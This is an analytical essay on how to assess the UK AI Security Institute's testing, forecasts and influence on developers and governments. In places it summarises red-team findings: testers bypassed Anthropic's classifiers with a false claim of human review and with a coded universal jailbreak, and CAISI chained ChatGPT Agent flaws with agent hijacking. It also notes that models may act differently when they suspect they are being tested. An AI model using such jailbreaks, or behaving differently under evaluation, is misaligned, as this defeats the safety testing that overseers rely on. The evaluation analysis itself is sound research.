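In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public sets of questions. On primary-school maths problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared code and logs, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so its software had lowered the first score by about six points.

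On a reading test, the gap came from the instructions each team gave the model. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The teams varied their instructions on purpose, to see how much they mattered, so the low British score doesn't show that AISI did poor work. But a competent team can underestimate a model by about nine points if it uses only basic instructions.

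UK AISI tries to limit its room for error by planning each test before it has the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and a draft report with the headline claims they expect to make. This makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards. However, testers settle the final prompts and settings only once they can try them on the model, and the reading scores changed because of the prompts. A second team therefore needs to see the final prompts as well as the plan.

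The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has ten members, including the European Union (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Its third joint exercise tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, Australian and EU teams ran two models through two public sets of hacking puzzles. The teams varied the prompts, tools and other settings, but the choice of puzzles made by far the most difference. The better model solved about two thirds of the puzzles in one set and about a tenth in the other. If two institutes publish different success rates for the same model, the first thing to check is whether they used the same tasks.

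Luck also affected the results. On about half the tasks in the easier set, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts but barely fell over the next five, which suggests that five attempts would often be enough for a team repeating the work.

The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and whether AI models could grade the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. Running more tests would not average out a bias towards leniency, so the agents would still look safer than they are.

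The two accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and had no effect on Model F. In AISI's summary, Model F is the one that got worse. The full report includes charts that support its version, so the labels in the summary are probably swapped. The error is minor, and readers can find it because both documents are public, but outsiders can't make the same check on results that AISI keeps secret.

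Teams that repeat the same flawed test will agree on the same wrong answer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance document, advises testers always to score answers in the same way, but to adapt the prompts to each model when the aim is to find out how much it can do. An evaluator checking AISI's work could ask a second team to repeat the tests in two ways. Using AISI's exact prompts and settings would expose mistakes in the code, and using the team's own best methods would show whether AISI had missed something.

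### What a low score means

A false negative is a test result that suggests a model lacks an ability it actually has. For a safety institute, this is the most dangerous kind of error, because it may lead a developer or minister to be less cautious.

One cause of wrong findings is stopping a test too soon. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers limit how many a model may use on a task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that no model completed it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, so anyone who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget went above 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder, and some tasks needed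 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular both found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

The joint exercise seemed to suggest the opposite, since doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. But the models were weaker and wasted many of their tokens, and UK AISI warned that the result might not hold for better models. A limit that was more than enough for last year's model can be too low for this year's, and it would be impossible to tell from the score alone.

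Faulty test environments are another cause. In the same exercise, the models ran into bugs in the simulated computers in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so the bugs don't explain every failure, but they may have lowered the success rates.

A low score shows that a model can do at least that much, and that these testers, with their tools and budget, got no further. A success is stronger evidence of what the model can do, as long as it didn't cheat. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated attacker could get a model to do. It also said that nobody should base strong claims on automated tests alone. A year later it acknowledged that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

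If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the score will be too high. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for refining and keeping the rest unseen until the end. Models may also behave differently when the prompt suggests they are being tested.

False negatives matter all the more because, under the system AISI described in 2024, experts do weeks of further work only when quick automated tests give worrying or surprising results. If a quick test misses a dangerous ability, the expert work that could reveal the mistake may never happen. AISI listed the reliability of the quick tests as an open question.

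An evaluator could estimate how often reassuring results from AISI's quick tests are wrong by picking some at random and giving those models the full expert test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts retest 40 reassuring results and find a dangerous ability in 6. Then about 15% of the reassuring results were wrong, although with only 40 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Retesting would be expensive, but it is hard to see how else AISI could find this out.

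### From written tests to the laboratory

Even a correct test score may be a poor guide to real-world danger. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that the best models beat people with PhDs by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions, and were up to 90% better than experts at advising on failed laboratory experiments. These scores don't establish whether an amateur with such a model could do dangerous laboratory work. AISI can't test that directly without creating the danger, so researchers use safer tasks that need similar skills.

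*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

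The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had chosen this measure in advance, so they couldn't have picked it to suit the result.

But the trial does not show that AI was useless, because with only nine successes in total, chance could have hidden a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

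The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they built after seeing the results. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Other results also hinted at a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

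The models were much less impressive in the laboratory than on written tests. This may be because experts write the test questions and know the right terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text.

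None of this makes AISI's written results wrong, because they measured what a model can supply, whereas the trial measured what beginners did with it. But on present evidence, an evaluator should mark down any AISI briefing that treats a written score as a measure of risk without further support. Nor should anyone use the trial to dismiss the risk. Hong and colleagues caution against reading it as a worst case, because the models were from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and a determined group might include somebody with laboratory skills.

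### Scoring forecasts

When an institute puts a probability on a future event, anyone can later check how good the forecast was. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasts below are invented.

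| Event within six months | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a new cyber test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| An open-weight model completes it too | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A model completes it for under £100 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A developer withdraws a model after an attack | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.70 / 4, or 0.175. That is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but four forecasts are far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

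The biology trial shows that a forecast can get a good Brier score and still be far off. In a linked study, biology experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 people did. If the prediction is treated as a 27% forecast for each person, the Brier score is (4 × 0.73² + 73 × 0.27²) / 77, or about 0.097. This looks good next to 0.25, yet the prediction was about five times the actual rate. A forecast of 0% for every participant would have scored better, at 0.052, despite being certain and wrong four times.

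When disasters are rare, an institute that predicted every month that none would happen could have an excellent Brier score until one did, and for some time afterwards. The score is informative only if it comes from events that could easily go either way, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by June. It also needs to be compared with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend continues.

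### How AISI's cyber estimates held up

The best public test of AISI's foresight is its estimate of how fast models are improving at hacking. Its testers define the length of each cyber task as the time a human expert would need to complete it. From each model's results, they calculate the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. They then fit a curve through the best models to estimate how many months that length takes to double.

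In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May. By then it had also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

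The two estimates lead to different plans. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year under the November estimate, which has it doubling every 8 months, and 5.9-fold under the February estimate of 4.7 months. AISI estimated that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Reaching tasks of about two hours from there takes three doublings, so a security agency that wanted its defences ready by then would have allowed 24 months on the November estimate and 14 on the February one.

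Strictly speaking, the November figure was not wrong. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute called the 8 months an "estimated upper bound", which allows for faster doubling, and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. But the summary gave "roughly every eight months" without that qualification, and a busy official is more likely to have read the summary.

Part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 may come from the choice of period. AISI illustrated the first figure with progress since early 2023. The second covers only the time since the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The starting date made a large difference in a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive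 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's first estimate may have been too slow mainly because it averaged a slow period with a fast one.

Other evidence supports the faster estimate. UK AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI also found that its own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out. Results from AISI, METR and Lyptus, which used different tasks, all give doubling times of about four to six months, so the speed is unlikely to be due to AISI's particular tasks.

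The method has nearly stopped working for the newest models. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results can't show how much longer a task it could handle. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit it could not calculate a figure, because the models succeed too often. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and relied on estimates for the others.

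A finding can also go out of date when a newer version of a model appears under the same name. AISI first tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Neither simulation includes active defenders, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

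AISI's warnings have been better than its numbers. It told the public in 2025 that cyber ability was growing exponentially, which was right and important. It noticed the faster pace within three months, although it took about three more to publish it, and it explained why its own figures might be wrong. But it was surprised twice, both times because models were improving faster than its last estimate. Its tight token limits and simple supporting software also make models look weaker than they are. An official who knew all this should have treated 8 months as the slow end of a range, but defenders have to be ready for the fast end.

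AISI could address this better by publishing probabilities than by always predicting faster progress. If it always predicted faster progress, it would seldom underestimate it, but the government would prepare too early and officials would learn to discount what AISI said. AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction", yet it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, which requires some view of the future. In November 2025 it could have put a probability on some model completing all of its longest tasks by the following May. Mythos Preview did so, so a forecast of 30% would have had a squared error of 0.49, and a forecast of 5% would have had an error of 0.90. A few dozen such forecasts a year, kept sealed where the subject is sensitive, would show whether AISI's warnings were improving.

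## Whether testing changed what developers and governments did

A developer that receives a correct finding from AISI may ignore it, or may fix the flaw for reasons of its own. There are too few developers for ordinary statistics to show whether testing made the difference. Suppose an institute picks two of four developers at random and tests their models, and those two have the strongest safeguards. If testing had no effect, this would still happen one time in six. Researchers usually want a chance of 1 in 20 or less before they rule out luck, so even the clearest result from four developers falls well short. The leading developers also test their own models, so none of them can serve as an untested comparison.

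Evaluators can instead take individual decisions, such as a repair or a piece of government advice, and ask what caused each one.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, described a method for judging whether a programme contributed to a result in *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a guide from ILAC, an initiative on learning in agricultural research. The method suits programmes that can't run an experiment. Mayne concludes that a programme contributed if four conditions hold. Its theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the main players accept it. The programme did what it planned. The expected chain of results occurred. Other influences made no significant difference, or the evaluator has acknowledged how much they contributed.

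The work has six steps. They are applied here to the claim that a developer strengthened its safeguards because of AISI.

1. Set the question. "Did AISI cause the improvement?" may have no answer, because many things caused it. Mayne suggests asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. The evaluator also decides how much certainty the funder needs, and whether a body of this size could plausibly have had the effect.
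2. Write out the theory of change and the risks to each step.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as test reports, release dates and company posts, including evidence about rival causes.
4. Assemble the story and look for the weak links. AISI can document its tests and reports well, but for what happened after a report arrived, outsiders mostly have the developer's word.
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weak, for instance by interviewing the engineers who made the repair.
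6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

Mayne allows three levels of rigour. At the lowest, the evaluator confirms that the programme delivered its outputs and relies on earlier research to show that such outputs work. This is enough for a vaccination campaign, because past campaigns have shown that vaccination produces immunity. No comparable research shows that AI test reports produce safer models, so AISI can't use this level. At the middle level, the evaluator checks whether the people the programme dealt with changed what they did, and whether the programme helped cause the change. At the highest, the evaluator traces the effects to the final result, which for AISI would mean finding out what would-be attackers did. The middle level is the realistic one for AISI, because the institute deals directly with developers and ministers.

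Contribution analysis shows an evaluator what evidence to look for, but gives little help in deciding how much weight each piece should have. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) fills this gap by adding process tracing. The paper tests the combination on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school, and concludes that it is better than either method alone.

### How much each piece of evidence should count

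Process tracing compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio used earlier to show that a quiet year is weak evidence.

Take the claim that a developer fixed a safeguard because of the institute's report. All the numbers here are invented. The evaluator starts out 40% confident in the claim and updates with this formula:

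New confidence = P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

P is the confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

The first piece of evidence is that the fix came after the report. If the report caused the fix, the chance of seeing this is 0.95, which allows for a few errors in the dates. If it didn't, the chance is still 0.6, because developers fix many flaws anyway. The evidence therefore raises confidence from 40% to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.36), or 51%, so a fix that follows a report is weak evidence that the report caused it.

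Next, the evaluator finds a dated internal record in which an engineer cites the report as the reason for the repair. Engineers often leave out their reasons, so the chance of finding such a record is 0.5 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.02, since somebody might have cited the report for a repair that was already under way. The record is therefore 25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the evaluator's confidence from 51% to 96%. The timing of the fix is weaker evidence, because it is only about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true.

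A failed search counts against the claim, but less so when the evaluator saw only some of the records. Finding no mention of the report would have lowered confidence from 51% to 35% if the evaluator had seen all the developer's records, but only to 44% if the developer had shown half of them. *QUALITATIVE METHODS*, a guide that covers process tracing, advises evaluators who fail to find an expected trace to ask whether they had full access.

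The 96% assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, neither makes the other more likely. They aren't independent if both come from the same repair ticket, but the error would be small here, because the record alone would raise 40% to 94%. The error can be much larger when several weak sources repeat one another. The AI Security Institute and NIST (2025) both said that government testing had led developers to improve their security, and referred readers to the developers' own posts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also reported what the companies had said. Suppose a statement of this kind is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Counting the developer's post and the three repetitions as four independent sources would raise 40% to 77%, while counting them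 as one source, which is closer to the truth, would raise it to 50%.

The probabilities are also matters of judgement. If engineers routinely attach outside reports to repairs they had already planned, the 0.02 might be 0.25, and the final confidence would be 68%. The evaluator should therefore choose the numbers before opening the records, and ideally a colleague should choose them separately. The World Bank advises listing beforehand the traces that each step would leave. According to BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce set explicit criteria of this kind, partly to reduce confirmation bias, when they evaluated a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

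### When the effect is an earlier fix

An evaluator can be 96% sure that a report caused a fix without knowing how much good the report did. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* warns that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate a programme's net effect. If the developer would have found the same flaw a few weeks later, the report's only benefit was that the fix came sooner.

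AISI can count that benefit in days of exposure avoided, which are the days between the actual fix and the date the developer would otherwise have made it, excluding days when the public could not use the model. Suppose, with invented dates, that a developer releases a model on 1 June, AISI reports a flaw on 10 June, and the developer fixes it on 12 June. If the developer's own monitoring would have led to a fix on 10 July, the report avoided 28 days of exposure. If the developer had not planned to release the model until September, the report would have avoided none.

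The evaluator can't know when the developer would have fixed a flaw if the institute had not found it, so the evaluator has to average over several possibilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer would have fixed the flaw 28 days later, a 30% chance that it would have taken 90 days, and a 20% chance that nobody would have noticed before the developer withdrew the model after 300 days. The average delay is 14 + 27 + 60, or 101 days. More than half of that comes from the least likely case, so finding out whether anyone else would ever have found the flaw is more useful than working out the exact week of the fix.

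Somebody else would probably have found some of the flaws that AISI reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its safety document for a model that can browse the web and run code, describes a team that patches universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses after release, using leads from social media, a bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) and monitoring of what users ask. Private researchers also get quick fixes. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw to OpenAI on 4 June and that OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. A fast fix after an AISI report therefore shows that the developer took the flaw seriously, but it might have done so whoever reported it.

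Attackers may be least likely to find the flaws that only a government tester would find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that AISI could read the reasoning of the company's internal safety monitor and tested with the system for banning users switched off. Real attackers have neither advantage, and OpenAI thinks some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. A day of exposure to a flaw is less dangerous when attackers are unlikely to find it, so the evaluator should weight days of exposure by the chance that an attacker would find the flaw.

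### What overlapping lists of flaws reveal

The institute can estimate more directly what a developer would have found by itself by looking at the developer's own list of flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the institute finds 20 flaws in a model and the developer finds 30, with 12 on both lists. Only the institute found the remaining 8 of its 20. If the developer searched as hard as it would have without the institute, additionality on that date is 8 / 20, or 40%. The institute may also have helped with the 12 shared flaws, if it reported some of them first and the developer fixed them sooner as a result.

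The overlap can also be used to estimate how many flaws neither side found. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture. Here the developer found 12 of the institute's 20 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws in the model, then its 30 flaws imply a total of 30 / 0.6, or 50:

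Total = (institute's flaws × developer's flaws) / shared flaws = (20 × 30) / 12 = 50

Together the two teams found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain. That estimate would help the institute decide whether to keep testing the same model.

To estimate the total, the developer has to leave the flaws the first team found unfixed while the second team searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this as a way to find out how many flaws a security review has missed. Doing this on a public model would be dangerous, but a developer could keep a private copy for the purpose. The estimate is for software that isn't changing, so it soon goes out of date if engineers keep altering the safeguards. Neither side has to show the other its findings. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs only three totals: the number of flaws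 found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. A trusted third party could match the two lists and release just those numbers.

The estimate of 50 assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This assumption usually fails because some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, the model might have 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones. If the institute finds 60% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, and the developer finds 90% and 15%, then on average the institute will find 20 flaws and the developer 30, with 12 in common. These are the same counts as before, but the true total is 100, twice the estimate.

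Sharing information has the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave government testers a list of weaknesses it had already documented. This is sensible because it saves testers from finding them again, but if sharing the list cut the overlap from 12 flaws to 4, the formula would give a total of 150. Testers could avoid this by working without the list for the first few days.

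It can also be unclear whether two findings are the same flaw. Two very different jailbreak prompts may exploit one weakness. In the example, an analyst who accepted only 10 matches would estimate 60 flaws, while one who accepted 15 would estimate 40. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs until it crashes, partly because of this problem and partly because the searches aren't independent.

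*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate versions of the method that account for differences in how easy flaws are to find and in testers' skill. These versions need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. AISI, CAISI, the developer and a private testing company would make four if they all tested the same version of a model. With only two lists, an evaluator can put some trust in the 8 flaws that only the institute found, but should treat the estimated total of 50 as rough and probably too low.

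### Fixes that developers have described

The fullest public accounts of what government testing changed are the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

In OpenAI's clearest example, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

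There are good reasons to believe this account. It required OpenAI to admit that its users had been exposed, which a company is unlikely to invent. The attack also required skill in both ordinary hacking and AI, so another tester might not have found it soon. However, OpenAI did not publish the dates or the repair record, and its post also promotes its partnership with governments.

AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and is harder to assess. Starting in May 2025, its testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The teams met about once a week. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of the classifiers that screen conversations for harmful content. It also closed gaps that could let harmful material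 through without triggering its moderation system.

OpenAI didn't say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether any led to none. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) calls the missing figure remediation coverage, the number of vulnerabilities fixed divided by the number identified. Calculating it requires a cut-off date, normally the product's release. AISI's testing ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so an evaluator would have to choose a date. For software with no clear release date, *After Cheap Discovery* suggests using the point when a person signs off the change.

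OpenAI also had other reasons to strengthen its safeguards. It had decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and its own rules then required extra protection. Its other testing of these safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. That may well be right, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to AISI and how much to everyone else working on them.

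Anthropic says AISI and CAISI tested several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which screen for jailbreaks. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the conversation, a weakness Anthropic then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in a coded form, and Anthropic says this led it to restructure the whole safeguard. A company might credit a government for a small patch out of politeness, but it is less likely to credit one for an expensive redesign unless that was largely true. Anthropic gave no dates for these changes and didn't say whether its bug bounty participants had found the same weaknesses.

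CyberScoop described the flaws found at the two companies as "previously undiscovered". OpenAI said the two flaws CAISI found were novel, but neither company said that all the flaws were new. If a developer already knew about a flaw, the testers' report may have added little.

The table grades these claims, along with several about government decisions examined below. A strong claim would need a dated record that an outsider could check. A moderate claim rests on a specific account by whoever made the change. A weak claim rests on general statements, timing, or the word of someone who benefits from the credit.

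| Claim | Who makes it | Supporting record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's report led OpenAI to fix two ChatGPT Agent flaws | OpenAI | Time to fix stated, but no dates or repair record | Moderate |
| A government jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguard | Anthropic | Attack and response described, but no dates | Moderate |
| AISI's reports led to fixes in OpenAI's biological safeguards | OpenAI | Kinds of fix listed, but not counted | Moderate |
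| AISI's work substantially strengthened those safeguards | AISI, as relayed by OpenAI | No published measure from before and after | Weak |
| AISI's work on Mythos led to advice for UK companies | A minister | Joint guidance exists, but no record of how it came about | Moderate |
| UK companies became safer as a result | Nobody, so far | None | No evidence |
| AISI's example led Australia to open its own centre | An Australian researcher | A visit, then a new centre | Weak |

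None of these claims earns the top grade. The records that could raise them probably exist, but inside the companies and the government.

### Mythos and the advice to British companies

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while Anthropic was keeping it from the public, and later tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. This testing may have affected both the companies that might come under attack and the models themselves.

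In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a minister said the government had responded to the risks, particularly from Mythos, by working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to advise companies and regulators. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister also said the NCSC and AISI had published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. So there is little doubt that AISI contributed to the advice.

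It is less clear what the advice would have contained without AISI. The NCSC advises companies on cyber threats anyway, and Anthropic had announced publicly that Mythos was dangerous. The minister added that many basic precautions make the new abilities less effective, and the NCSC already supported organisations through its Cyber Essentials scheme. AISI may therefore have added more urgency than content. An evaluator could check this by searching the drafts for facts that only someone with access to the model could have known at the time.

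The order of events also needs checking. AISI lists its posts from newest to oldest, and a post about its work with the NCSC on using AI for cyber defence appears just below its results for Mythos Preview. AISI therefore published that post no later than the results, so the published results can't have prompted it, although private early findings might have.

Nobody has shown that British companies acted on the advice. A suitable measure would be what *After Cheap Discovery* calls deployment coverage, the share of published vulnerabilities that an organisation has patched in the software it runs. If companies that received direct advice began patching faster than similar companies that did not, and both groups had patched at the same rate beforehand, the advice would be the likely cause.

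It is less clear whether testing changed the models. One peer said that AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including weaknesses that could let users get instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but didn't say whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses. Another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was dealing with a jailbreak that threatened cyber security. The minister replied that AISI gives developers feedback and publishes its findings.

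Those answers don't show whether Anthropic fixed everything serious before the launch or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The evaluator would need the status of each finding on launch day and the reason any were left unfixed. If AISI found a serious weakness and Anthropic knowingly launched with it, the testing was accurate but didn't change the decision to launch.

On the evidence of the debate, AISI can't claim any credit for the withdrawal of both Anthropic models. One peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make them unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen, and the minister confirmed that they had become unavailable worldwide. Another peer understood that the American government had acted because of security flaws in the model, but nobody in the debate said that AISI had found those flaws or that its reports had influenced Washington.

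### Comparing tested and untested models

A simpler method would be to compare the models an institute has tested with those it hasn't. For example, NIST reports that CAISI found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American models. CAISI has worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its help could be part of the reason. But American and Chinese developers also differ in their resources, customers and the priority they give to security, which could also explain the gap.

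Comparing tested models with untested ones can overstate the effect of testing. Suppose that, without government testing, an expert would need six hours to break a careful developer's safeguards and one hour to break a careless developer's. Testing would add an hour to either. Only the careful developer invites the testers in, so its safeguards last seven hours and the careless developer's last one. Testing caused one hour of that six-hour gap, and the other five were there before testing.

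The AI Security Institute's choice of models adds to the problem. It concentrates on frontier models likely to be used in high-stakes settings, which developers have the most reason to protect even without testing. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if testers started with the models that worried them most.

AISI could make a fairer comparison within a single developer. Suppose it planned to test a model's safeguards against 12 kinds of misuse. It could choose six at random to test now and leave the other six for three months, then check whether safeguards against the first six had improved more. There are 924 ways to choose six from 12, so a clear result would be hard to attribute to chance. Testing safeguards separately is feasible, since OpenAI has already let AISI switch off individual ones to do this. Repairs for one kind of misuse might also protect against others, which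 would make testing look less effective than it was. AISI should also exclude the most dangerous kinds of misuse from the random selection and test those immediately.

### Influence on ministers and other governments

Ministers draw on many sources, so it rarely makes sense to ask whether AISI alone caused a decision. In *Evaluating impact from research*, Reed, Ferré and colleagues (2021) note that a single research project is seldom the only cause of a social change. They distinguish a sufficient cause, which could have produced the result alone, from a necessary one, without which it would not have happened. AISI could reasonably aim to show that its work was necessary to a decision, or at least that the minister would have decided later without it.

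Citations are the easiest evidence to collect. When the UK government published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said it would use the report to inform policy decisions, and an evaluator can now check which decision papers cite it. But a citation is fairly weak evidence, because officials often add references to support a choice they have already made. Successive drafts of a decision paper are stronger evidence. If a draft recommended one option, AISI briefed the officials writing it the next day, and the following draft recommended another option for reasons taken from the briefing, then the briefing very likely changed the recommendation.

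Interviews can explain what the papers leave out, but officials and AISI's staff both have reasons to exaggerate. Officials like to appear guided by evidence, and praising a government institute has no downside for them. AISI's staff want to believe that their work matters, and they need the Treasury to believe it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official would call AISI "very influential" 90% of the time if it had changed the decision and 70% of the time if it hadn't. An evaluator who was 40% confident that AISI had changed the decision should be only 46% confident after hearing the compliment.

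The interviewer can learn more by asking what shaped the decision before mentioning AISI, and by talking to officials who opposed the decision. Jade Leung is both AISI's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser. Her two posts probably give AISI real influence in Downing Street, but she would be describing advice she had both given and received, so the evaluator would need somebody else to confirm her account.

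Influence abroad is even harder to establish. The Indian Express reports that Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and that Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, called AISI a template for other countries. But several other countries have set up similar bodies, and rapid progress in AI gave all of them a reason to. The visit may have affected the centre's design more than the decision to open it, and an evaluator could test that by comparing Australian plans from before and after the visit.

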